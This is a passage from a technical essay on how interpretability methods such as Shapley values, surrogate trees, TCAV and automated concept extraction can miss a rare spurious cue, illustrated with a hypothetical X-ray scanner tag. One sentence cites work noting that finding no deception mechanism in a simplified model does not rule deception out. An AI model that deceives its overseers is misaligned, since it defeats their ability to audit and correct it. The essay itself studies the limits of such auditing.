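Lundberg and colleagues also plotted scores over time for a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, using data on 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They used Shapley values for the loss, so each feature's score was its contribution to the model's error. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but a plot for one of the rooms showed clearly when it began. A similar plot for general anaesthesia revealed a real and previously unknown problem in the hospital's records system, which had temporarily affected some of the procedures.

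These examples are good evidence that the individual scores contain information that averages lose, but it is less certain that people will find it. In the test with the operating rooms, the researchers already knew which of the 2,185 features to plot. Okeson and colleagues object that examining every plot is too much work when there are hundreds or thousands of features, which is why developers use summary statistics. If the software draws rows only for the features with the highest means, it never draws the tag's row.

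The interviews also suggest that people can overlook such plots even when they have them. The first notebook contained a summary plot and a scatter plot for every feature, and the developers could explore them freely. Most still described the model in terms of a few features ranked highest by mean, and typically explored only three to five. Okeson and colleagues conclude that the information in the plots did not stand out enough to prevent overconfidence. This is a weak test of the plots because it involved only seven people and no planted cue, but the developers were experienced, and less experienced users may well do worse.

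Users could combine the two approaches. They could use a ranking by range to choose which plots to open, then check in the plots whether a large range comes from one strange input or from ten images with the same mark. This relies on the individual scores being right, which impossibility results for attribution methods call into question.

### When a low score justifies dropping a feature

After ranking features, scientists often discard those with low average scores. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examined whether a small mean absolute Shapley value implies that a feature has little influence on the model.

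A model can depend on a feature even when that feature's importance score is zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with data only on a ring-shaped region. The function clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring. The standard calculation combines one input's features with values from other inputs, and some of those combinations lie off the ring. The researchers chose the function's values there so that all the effects on the ring cancelled. Their constructed example proves that such cancellation can happen, but not that it is common in trained networks.

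Their remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before computing the scores. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the shuffled rows can contain any combination of values. If a feature's Shapley value is exactly zero for every combination that can arise this way, the model does not depend on that feature at all within those combinations. A feature with a small but non-zero score gets a weaker guarantee. Let f be a model with outputs between 0 and 1, and let ε be an upper limit on the feature's mean absolute Shapley value over the shuffled distribution. Then some function g that doesn't use the feature satisfies

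E[(f(X) − g(X))²] < d²ε,

where d is the number of features and the average is over the shuffled distribution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating Shapley values, with an additional error term for the finite sample.

The guarantee limits the average error, and a rare cue adds little to that average. Suppose the tag raises the predicted probability from 5% to 89% in every image that contains it, a change of 0.84. Dropping the tag causes an average squared error of about 0.84² × 0.001, or 0.0007. By this measure the tag is safe to discard, even though the simplified model's prediction is off by about 0.84 for every tagged patient. Shuffling doesn't help, because the tag still appears in only ten rows.

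Shuffling can also make a rare cue rarer. Suppose the tag is a letter and a number that appear only together, in 0.1% of images, and the network responds only to the pair. After shuffling, they appear together in about one row in a million. The theorem then gives almost no information about the images in which the network uses the tag.

The factor d² limits the guarantee further. Since f is between 0 and 1, a bound of 1 or more on the squared error is useless. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so a pixel's score would have to be below about 0.0000000004 to bring the bound under 1. The theorem is better suited to tables with a few columns, but even then Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend other methods as a first choice for removing features. SAGE may also be unsuitable for deciding which features to remove. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples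 by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the properties that define Shapley values don't make them suitable for choosing a set of features.

### Pixels, tokens and cues that move

A real X-ray network receives pixels rather than a single input called "tag present", so the tag's effect is divided among the pixels it covers. Suppose the tag always covers the same 200 pixels, and each adds 0.025 to the log-odds when the tag is there. The mean absolute Shapley value of each pixel is then 0.01/200, or 0.00005.

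Squaring helped the tag when it was a single feature, but hurts it when it is a group of 200 pixels. Each pixel has 1/200 of the tag's weight, so its permutation importance (in the log-odds version) is the tag's 0.05 divided by 200², or about 0.000001. The importances of all 200 pixels add up to only 0.00025. If the network can recognise the tag from any part of it, shuffling one pixel doesn't change the output, so every pixel scores zero.

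Gregorutti and colleagues worked out how fast permutation importance falls when several features carry similar information. They considered m normally distributed features, each with correlation τ with the outcome and correlation c with each of the others. The importance of each one is

2 (τ / (1 − c + mc))².

With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a feature scores 0.98 on its own, 0.44 when it is one of two, and about 0.001 when it is one of 62. Scores from random forests trained on simulated data followed this curve closely.

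Experiments by Covert and colleagues on the MNIST digits show the same problem with real pixels. One method, feature ablation, retrains the model without a feature and records how much worse it performs. Removing one pixel made almost no difference to the retrained models, so the scores were meaningless. Permutation importance gave noisy scores, with negative values for many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are. SAGE gave a more plausible map. The researchers also added up the scores of random sets of features and compared the totals with the performance of models trained on those sets. For SAGE, the correlation was 0.99 on the bank-marketing data but only 0.49 on MNIST.

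Dividing the credit also lowers the scores of other signals, so it doesn't always put a localised cue at a disadvantage. A map of average pixel scores reflects how concentrated a signal is as well as how much it matters. If the effect of the front view is spread evenly over all 50,176 pixels, each has a mean absolute Shapley value of about 0.000005, a tenth of the value for a pixel in the tag. The map could then show the tag more clearly than the front view, even though the front view ranks higher among the named features. An abnormality concentrated in one part of the lung could still score higher than both.

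All of this assumes that the tag stays in one place. If it can appear in any of 100 separate places, it covers each pixel a hundredth as often, and the pixel's expected average score falls by about the same factor. Varying the position can also hide common cues. For example, a mark might appear in half of all images and cover 200 pixels with the same total effect as the tag. In a fixed place, each of its pixels has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.0125. If the mark varies among 100 separate places, each pixel scores about a fiftieth of that, because the mark covers it in only 0.5% of images.

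Average pixel maps are easier to interpret for MNIST because the digits are all centered. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may be part of a horse in one picture and part of the sky in the next, so its average score doesn't describe any particular thing.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the token in position 40 differs from document to document. Averaging the scores for each word wherever it occurs, instead of by position, partly solves this problem. It combines the scores for a single-word cue, but it can still hide a cue made of several words. Suppose a four-word phrase moves the output by 5 and appears in 0.1% of documents, and one of its words appears in 20% of documents. The word gets about a quarter of the credit, 1.25, when the phrase is present, but only one in 200 documents with the word contains the phrase. If the word has no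 effect elsewhere, its average score over the documents that contain it is about 0.006.

Unlike a word, which stays the same wherever it appears in a text, a tag on an X-ray affects different pixels depending on where it is. To average the tag's effect over many X-rays, the software would first have to recognise that marks in different places are the same tag.

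## Stand-in models and rules that describe the whole network

A rule such as "if the scanner tag is present, report disease" describes what the network does when the tag appears, while a ranking only gives the tag a number. Stand-in models, which researchers usually call "surrogates", consist of such rules or of a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions.

### Making a stand-in and measuring its fidelity

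To make a stand-in, researchers run the network on a set of inputs and record its outputs. They then train a decision tree on the same inputs, using these outputs as labels instead of the true ones. The tree learns to predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes. TREPAN is one such method, and *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a simple version of it that reuses the network's training inputs.

A stand-in is still a different model from the network, and *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) stresses that users need to know how closely the two match. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which they give the same answer. For a network f, a stand-in g and n inputs, it is

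F = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)],

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they differ. High fidelity doesn't imply high accuracy. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear stand-in closely matched a network that predicted medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.92, but underperformed on the actual costs.

A readable tree for the X-ray network needs named properties, such as "front view" or "tag present", because questions about single pixels would mean little to a reader. If nobody recorded which images have a tag, no tree can use that property. Suppose somebody did record it, and the tag changes the network's output to "disease" in all ten tagged images. A tree that doesn't use the tag can match the network on every untagged image and be wrong about all ten tagged ones. Its fidelity is still 99.9%, because it agrees with the network on 9,990 of the 10,000 images.

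Few stand-ins match a network that closely. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports an average fidelity of 89%, even though its networks were trained to be easier for trees to imitate. A tree with 89% fidelity differs from the network on 1,100 of 10,000 images. Adding a question about the tag would raise the tree's fidelity to 89.1% at most.

Comparing probabilities instead of answers may not help. For numerical outputs, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity as one minus the average relative error. The relative error between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so ten images can still lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

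### Why a size limit removes the tag

People can only read a small tree, so researchers limit its size. Average fidelity scores a rule by the number of images whose answer it corrects, and a rule about the tag can correct at most ten. If a list is limited to eight rules, the best list leaves out the tag whenever eight other rules would each correct more than ten images.

A limit on depth makes a test for the tag even less worthwhile. A tree of depth three applies at most three tests to each image and can sort the images into eight groups. If the tag test comes first, only two tests remain for the 9,990 untagged images, so the tree can sort them into four groups instead of eight. If the tag test comes last, it corrects only the tagged images that reach that branch, perhaps one or two of the ten.

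Most software builds a tree one question at a time and doesn't search for the best tree overall. It often chooses the question that most reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the answers in a group are. If the network reports disease for a fraction q of a group, the impurity is 2q(1 − q). A question that splits the group into shares a and 1 − a, with disease rates q₁ and q₂, reduces the impurity by

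2a(1 − a)(q₁ − q₂)².

Suppose the network reports disease for 10% of images. A question about the tag reduces the impurity by about 0.0016. A question that splits the images into halves with disease rates of 13% and 7% reduces it by 0.0018. The software would therefore choose the second question first, although the answer barely helps predict the network's output for any one image. Many programs also let users set a minimum number of inputs per final group, and any minimum above ten rules out a separate group for the tagged images.

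Training the stand-in on the network's log-odds with squared error would help the tag, as squaring did with permutation importance, but the front view would still take the tag's place.

A larger tree could include the tag, but it would be harder to read. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) notes that a complete tree for a complex model can be "intractably large". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same trade-off for explanations of a network's internal workings, where a minimal explanation "may omit variables that matter on rare inputs".

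### Small sets of features that settle the answer

A global probabilistic explanation, the set of at most k features that best settles the network's answer, is shorter than a tree because it doesn't give the answer itself. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* measures how good a set K is by drawing a random input x and then a second input z, which matches x on the features in K and is random otherwise. The relevance of K is the probability that the network gives both inputs the same answer:

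R(K) = P[f(x) = f(z)], where z and x agree on K.

For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the best set of three tests was whether a defendant was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Two defendants who have the same results on all three tests get the same prediction about 86% of the time.

Relevance and fidelity differ slightly. In a group where the network reports disease for 10% of images, a tree that always answers "no disease" has a fidelity of 90%, but the relevance is only 82%, the chance that two random images get the same answer (0.9² + 0.1²). A rare cue has little effect on either measure. If the features in K determine the network's answer for every untagged image, leaving out the tag lowers relevance by at most about 0.002, or twice the tag's prevalence. Even the best possible set of five features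 will therefore omit the tag if five others each add more than that.

The paper's algorithm treats the network's answer as a weighted sum of patterns, each involving certain features. The squares of the weights add up to 1. The relevance of a set of features K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights of the patterns that involve only features in K. The algorithm estimates the large weights by running the network on many generated inputs. It then discards features with little total squared weight and compares every set of up to k of the remaining features. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the chosen set is within ε of the best possible, where the user chooses ε and δ.

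Their experiments used ε = 0.35, which is 175 times the most that the tag could add. The results were much better than this guarantee. On small networks with 8 to 20 input features, the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the largest reported shortfall was 0.004, which is still twice the most the tag could add. With five features allowed, the algorithm would also normally discard the tag early, because the cut-off is a total of 0.02 and the tag's total is at most 0.004.

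Setting ε to 0.002 would require about 940 million times as many samples, since the number of samples is proportional to 1/ε⁴. Runs with five features took between 4 and 41 minutes. If running time grew at the same rate, the 4-minute run would take about 7,000 years.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* also warns about explanations computed from a small set of observed inputs. When there are many features, the set covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the chosen features may "fail to capture the true logic" of the network. The main concern is features that matter only in combination, which greedy methods can miss because they add one feature at a time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses a greedy method to find small global explanations with a proven approximation guarantee. In a constructed test where several features mattered only together, a greedy search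 stopped too early in 28 of 30 runs, while the new algorithm found the full set every time.

Both search methods compared in this test could draw fresh inputs, so the test didn't measure the harm done by a small sample. Generating inputs also wouldn't make the tag more common, because the algorithm draws each feature at roughly its usual rate. About 0.1% of the generated inputs would have a tag.

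### Close matches that fail on unfamiliar data

The tree that leaves out the tag has 99.9% fidelity only while tags are rare. At the new hospital from the earlier example, 30% of images have a tag, and the tag changes the network's answer in four-fifths of those. The tree would disagree with the network on 24% of images there, so its fidelity would fall to 76%.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a stand-in and the true model have average losses within ε₀ of each other on familiar data, but the stand-in's average loss is at least δ higher in some region. If a share λ of the data now comes from that region and the rest is still familiar data, the stand-in's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀, though the theorem doesn't show how to find the region. The same inequality holds for disagreement with a network.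 With λ = 0.3, δ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.001, the bound is 0.239, close to the 24% from direct counting.

Experiments have also found simplified models that match a network on familiar data but diverge from it elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified part of a network's internals, rather than fitting trees to its answers, and compared the result with the original. They used small transformers, the design behind most language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which control which earlier parts of a text affect each prediction.

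The first networks learned to predict closing brackets from 200,000 training sequences, which had 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. One attention head represented each position in a sequence with vectors of 32 numbers. Using 1,000 of the training sequences, the researchers simplified the network by keeping only the directions in which these vectors varied most. With four directions kept, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it.

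A simplified model can also make a network look better than it is. In another test, the researchers restricted the head to the position with the highest attention score. This version matched the original well except on sequences with deeper nesting than in training. On those sequences, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified the attention heads one at a time, agreement with the original network was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to help copy words from earlier in the code. For repeated words, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. But agreement did not clearly drop on Java code with deeper nesting.

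These experiments contained no planted rare cue, but Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplified models may keep only the most strongly represented features and lose rare ones that matter on unfamiliar data. The arithmetic supports this, because a cue in 0.1% of inputs would have to move the network's internal state about 16 times as far as a feature in half the inputs to produce the same variance. They also suggest that including unfamiliar data when simplifying the network might reduce the gap, but this requires having such data.

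Later work found similar failures in circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) explain in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that standard methods average each connection's attribution score over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In one task, a language model read which object was in each of eight boxes and then had to name the object in one box. A circuit found from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 matches the whole model, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

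Averaging doesn't always remove a minority signal, however. When Rai and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks, the resulting circuit often worked for both. In one small model, the mixed circuit scored 88% as high on a task that made up 30% of the mixture as that task's own circuit did. They varied the proportions in steps of ten percentage points, so the experiment has little bearing on a cue that appears in 0.1% of inputs.

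Feature dictionaries can have the same problem. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that dictionaries describe a network less faithfully when its inputs change, and the fix they propose needs a sample of the new inputs. Choosing the explanation with the best fidelity score isn't a reliable solution either. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), such a score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above a better one. In one set of misranked pairs, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance on new data by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

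### Typical behaviour and fidelity by group

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that stand-ins are meant to describe typical behaviour. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* describes a tree with 89% fidelity as trustworthy "in most cases". It treats perfect fidelity as undesirable, because a network should handle some difficult inputs better than a small tree can. By this standard, the tree without the tag succeeds, because it matches the network's answers on 9,990 of 10,000 images.

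This is a good defence of the tree as a summary, but it doesn't show that the network never uses the tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point about searching a simplified model for signs of deception. If researchers find none, they can conclude only that they didn't find a mechanism for deception in the simplified model.

Researchers can also report fidelity for each group of inputs, or give the lowest group figure as a worst case. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) did this for two kinds of stand-in, one of them a small decision tree, and found gaps of up to 13.5% between a group's fidelity and the average. Gaps remained even when the original models had trained on equal numbers of examples from each group.

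Suppose the network is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, including all ten with a tag, and that 200 of the images come from the scanner that prints tags. The tree that matches the network on every untagged image then has these fidelities:

| Images compared | Fidelity | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 99.9% | The network's answers |
| The 1,000 that the network gets wrong | 99% | True diagnoses |
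| The 200 from the scanner that prints tags | 95% | A record of which scanner took each image |
| The ten with a tag | 0% | A record of which images have a tag |

*NN2Rules* measures fidelity on the network's errors because people often use explanations to find faults. A related reason to examine errors is that an explanation of how a model succeeds may not explain why it fails (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026). For the tag, fidelity on errors is ten times as sensitive as overall fidelity, but a score of 99% would hardly alarm anyone. Only the last row makes the problem obvious, and someone would have to suspect the tag already to compute it.

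Measuring the worst-case agreement between the tree and the network over single images requires no groups, but it isn't informative. The two either agree on an image or they don't, so a disagreement on any one image gives the lowest possible score.

*Position* (2026) warns that checking an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends tests on data where competing shortcuts no longer work. For the X-ray network, that could mean adding tags to images of healthy patients. This again requires someone to know which shortcut to test.

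Users can learn something without naming the tag by looking at the images on which the tree and the network disagree. With 99.9% fidelity there are only ten, all showing the same mark. With 89% fidelity there could be 1,100, of which fewer than 1% have a tag. Sorting them by the size of the disagreement would help, because the tag moves the log-odds by 5, so tagged images would probably come near the top. But this works only if the evaluation sample contains tagged images and someone looks at them.

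## Concept-based explanations

A decision tree can use the scanner tag only if somebody has recorded which images have one, and a map of average pixel scores can miss the tag if its position varies between images. Concept-based explanations are meant to avoid both problems by using the network's internal activations, the numbers a hidden layer produces for each image. A list of 1,000 activations can be treated as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Images with stripes often lie further along some direction in this space than images without them, wherever the stripes are in the picture. That direction represents the concept "striped", and researchers can measure how the network's output changes along it.

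In some concept-based methods, people choose the concept and supply examples of it. In others, software extracts concepts from the activations and people interpret them afterwards. Both kinds of method can miss a rare cue, but for different reasons.

### Testing a concept that people supply

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the best-known method for testing a user-chosen concept. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The software runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one hidden layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary,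 pointing towards the activations of the striped pictures.

The software then takes zebra images and measures how sensitive the network is to this direction. Let f(x) be the activations for a zebra image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for "zebra". The directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive:

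TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images).

A score of 0.9 means that a slight push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images.

Any set of pictures produces some direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one widely used image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in some layers, but the test filtered it out.

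Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on captions, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this. By contrast, when 50 people studied heatmaps from such networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that TCAV can measure reliance on a suspected cue. But every training picture had a caption, and the researchers knew to test for it.

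### A score that does not depend directly on prevalence

TCAV measures how the network would respond to more of a concept, even on images that don't contain it. Suppose the X-ray network's output rises steadily along the direction for the scanner tag. The derivative is then positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1 no matter how many images contain the tag, even if none do. Because the examples that define the concept can come from outside the evaluation sample, TCAV can detect reliance on a cue that the sample doesn't contain, unlike an average of attribution scores for the tag.

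This helps only if someone thinks of testing the tag. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) points out that people "might fail to choose the right concepts to query" and that the number of possible concepts is unlimited. A radiologist might test for a chest tube, the patient's age or the angle of the image, but would probably think of a small printed tag only after seeing it on a suspicious case.

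Even if someone does suspect the tag, there may be too few examples to find its direction. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one successful test, but the evaluation sample has only ten tagged images. With ten tagged and ten random images in 1,000 dimensions, countless boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, and many of them have little to do with the tag. If all ten tagged images came from portable scanners, for example, the direction might partly represent how portable scans look. The significance test is unlikely to detect this problem, because it varies the random images but reuses the same ten tagged images.

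More examples don't guarantee a good direction either. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) studied post-hoc concept bottlenecks. These replace the end of a trained network with a layer that scores each concept by its concept activation vector, then predicts the class from a weighted sum of the scores. Each vector came from roughly 100 images. In many cases, even the concepts that mattered most to a prediction were absent from the bird photograph. One cause was that some concepts naturally occur together, so a direction fitted to one may also respond to another. The study planted no cues, but the same confusion could easily affect a direction labelled "tag".

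Users who know what the tag looks like can make as many examples as they need by pasting it onto other X-rays. The shortage of examples is therefore mostly a problem for cues that are hard to copy, such as the look of a particular scanner. The shortage also affects attempts to repair a network. Delzer and Bender note that methods that use concept activation vectors to suppress a cue need at least some images labelled for whether they contain it. The automated labelling they tried worked poorly when very few images broke the usual link between cue and class.

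### Effect size and flat derivatives

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each derivative. The slight brightness in half of the X-rays, which adds 0.01 to the log-odds, can therefore get the same score of 1 as the tag, which adds 5. A user who tested 30 concepts might find 15 with a score near 1 and have no reason to look at the tag first.

Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take account of magnitude. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based tools, defines one such measure, the average of the derivatives themselves. But a derivative is the change in output per unit of movement, so a concept's effect also depends on how far it moves the activations. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2.5 per unit along both the tag and brightness directions, giving both an average derivative of 2.5. The tag moves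 the activations by 2 units and adds 5 to the log-odds, while the brightness moves them by 0.004 units and adds 0.01.

The derivative can also be zero on images without the tag. Suppose one hidden unit responds to the tag, with an activation a of 0 for untagged images and 2 for tagged ones, and the concept activation vector points exactly along this unit. The table compares three ways the log-odds could depend on a, assuming that 1,000 of the 10,000 images are labeled "disease" and that TCAV uses those 1,000.

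| Amount added to the log-odds | Derivative without the tag | Derivative with the tag | TCAV score | Effect of adding the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5a | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 × max(0, a − 1) | 0 | 5 | at most 0.01 | 5 |
| 5 × min(1, max(0, a − 0.5)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the second row, the network responds only to activations above a threshold. A slight increase from 0 has no effect, so only tagged images have a positive derivative. Because at most ten of the 1,000 images are tagged, prevalence now limits the score. In the third row, the response also has a ceiling, which tagged images have already passed, so the derivative is zero for every image in the sample. Both scores differ from 0.5, so the significance test would not necessarily reject them, and a user would probably conclude that the tag doesn't raise the network's estimate.

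Thresholds are common in neural networks because many hidden units output zero until their input is high enough. In practice, the vector would not line up perfectly with one unit and would also include small amounts of other features. These would determine the sign wherever the response to the tag was flat, so the score could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the tag.

Moving the activations by the full distance the tag would move them, instead of by an infinitesimal step, gives the correct effect of 5 in all three rows. Pasting the tag onto the images and running the network again also gives 5 in each row, and doesn't require a concept direction.

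Users could also apply TCAV to the last hidden layer. The class score there is usually a weighted sum of the activations, so the derivative is the same for every image and can't be near zero for only some of them. But the tag may no longer have its own direction in that layer. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explains that images of the same class become more alike towards the end of a network and that their separate concepts blend together. A direction fitted to tagged images in the last layer might just be the direction for "disease", which would score 1 whether or not the network used the tag. Concepts are easier to separate in earlier layers, but *CRAFT* warns that derivatives get noisier with distance from the output.

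### Letting software find the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE (automated concept-based explanation) so that people would not have to choose concepts in advance. It explains one class at a time. In their experiments, ACE took 50 training images of a class and divided each one at three levels of detail, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It enlarged each segment to the size of a full image, ran it through the network and recorded the activations. It then grouped segments with similar activations into 25 clusters and kept only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster. Each resulting cluster was a candidate concept, and TCAV scored its importance.

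ACE can find spurious cues that nobody named. For one widely used network, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training images inspected, 48 contained a jersey. The concepts also made sense to people. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six image segments, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts.

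A rare cue has little chance of appearing in ACE's list. Suppose all ten tagged X-rays are among the 1,000 images labelled "disease". A random sample of 50 of these images contains no tagged image about 60% of the time, and usually only one otherwise. That image might produce three segments showing the tag, one at each level of detail, among the sample's 7,250 segments. With 25 clusters, these three would almost certainly join a larger cluster, probably far from its centre, and ACE would discard them.

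If the tag did get its own cluster, ACE would delete it. Ghorbani and colleagues remove clusters whose segments come from only one or a few images. Of the rest, they keep a cluster only if it meets one of these conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the images.
- Its segments come from more than a quarter of the images, and it has more segments than there are images.
- It has more than twice as many segments as there are images.

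A small mark that produces three segments per image would have to appear in at least 17 of the 50 images for ACE to keep it. By this calculation, ACE would delete even the source tag on the PASCAL horse photographs, which would appear in only about ten of 50 images.

Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately delete infrequent clusters. Their example is a patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van, which produces many similar segments but has nothing to do with police vans in general. The rule is sensible for summarising what the network typically uses to recognise a class, because without it the list would include many coincidental patterns. But one can't tell from the activations alone whether a cluster from one image is an irrelevant patch of grass or a tag that decides the answer, and ACE deletes the cluster before measuring its effect on the output.

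### A limited number of places

Even without such rules, a concept has to compete for a place in the list. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods are versions of one problem. Let A be a table with a row of activations for each image or piece of an image. The software looks for a table V of k concept directions and a table U of amounts, which records how much of each concept each row contains, such that the error

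‖A − UVᵀ‖²

is as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the ones rebuilt from the concepts. In ACE, each row can use only one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, forbids negative numbers in U and V, so it builds every row by adding concepts together and never by subtracting them.

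To see which concepts win places, suppose each concept has its own direction at right angles to the others, and no two appear in the same image. Concept j appears in a fraction pⱼ of the n images and moves the activations by a distance sⱼ when it is present. Leaving it out adds

n · pⱼ · sⱼ²

to the error. The best list of k concepts therefore contains the k concepts with the largest values of pⱼsⱼ², which is prevalence times the error that the concept removes per image. For factorisation, and for PCA if the software doesn't first subtract the average activations, this result is exact under these assumptions. If concepts appear together, it is only approximate, because one direction can cover parts of several concepts.

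The tag appears in 10 of the 10,000 X-rays. A pattern that appears in 2,000 of them and moves the activations equally far in each removes 200 times as much error. To match it, the tag would have to move the activations about 14 times as far, since 14² is roughly 200. Suppose 25 such patterns exist and the list has 25 places. The tag then accounts for 0.02% of the total squared activations, so someone who added concepts until the error stopped falling noticeably would stop before reaching the tag. Some lists are much shorter. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 50 images and ten concepts per class by default.

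The number sⱼ measures how far a concept moves the activations, and this may differ greatly from how much it affects the output. The later layers can turn a small movement into a large change in log-odds. Conversely, as Fel and colleagues point out, grass may account for much of the network's activity on pictures of St Bernards without being important for recognising the breed. The software measures importance only for concepts it has already extracted, so a decisive tag that moves the activations only slightly is left off the list and gets no importance score.

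In practice, concept lists leave out a great deal. When Fel and colleagues applied the methods to the last layer of a ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for factorisation and 0.66 for clustering, where 0 would be perfect. Much of what was missing may be noise, but it could also include a rare cue. Longer lists help, but they can still miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that a feature dictionary trained on bird photographs had no separate entry for purple underparts, because so few of the birds had them.

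*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests how much leaving out a concept reduces accuracy. The benchmark uses artificial pictures of robots, labelled by a known rule, and concept bottleneck models, which predict a class from a list of concepts. A simulated user could correct the model's errors on listed concepts, but could not supply missing ones. With every listed concept corrected, a model that used automatically discovered concepts correctly classified about 77% of the robots affected by a missing concept and 92% of the others. A model with the complete list correctly classified about 91% and 93%. The rule weighted several features, so no single concept decided the label. Leaving out a concept that can decide the label alone, as the tag can, could reduce accuracy more.

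### Giving a rare concept a larger share

The tag's prevalence depends on which images are counted, and a choice that Fel and colleagues made in CRAFT could raise it. They explain a class using the images that the network assigns to it, regardless of their true labels. They warn that using only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. Suppose the network reports disease for 1,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, including all ten with a tag. The tag's prevalence is 0.1% in the whole sample but 1% among these images. Selecting images by their true label would exclude any healthy patients with a tag, who are the ones the tag causes the network to misdiagnose.

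The second choice is to apply the method repeatedly. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of images in which it is most active and factorises their activations again, using an earlier layer. Suppose the first round produces a vague concept such as "bright shapes near the edge", and all ten tagged images are among the 100 that activate it most. The tag then appears in 10% of the images in the second round. No other pattern can appear in more than 100 images, so at equal strength none can remove more than ten times as much error as the tag. This gives the tag a reasonable chance of a place among the new concepts. But it only works if the tag strongly activates some broader concept and the user decides to break that concept down. If the concept's typical examples look like ordinary rib edges, the user would have no reason to do so.

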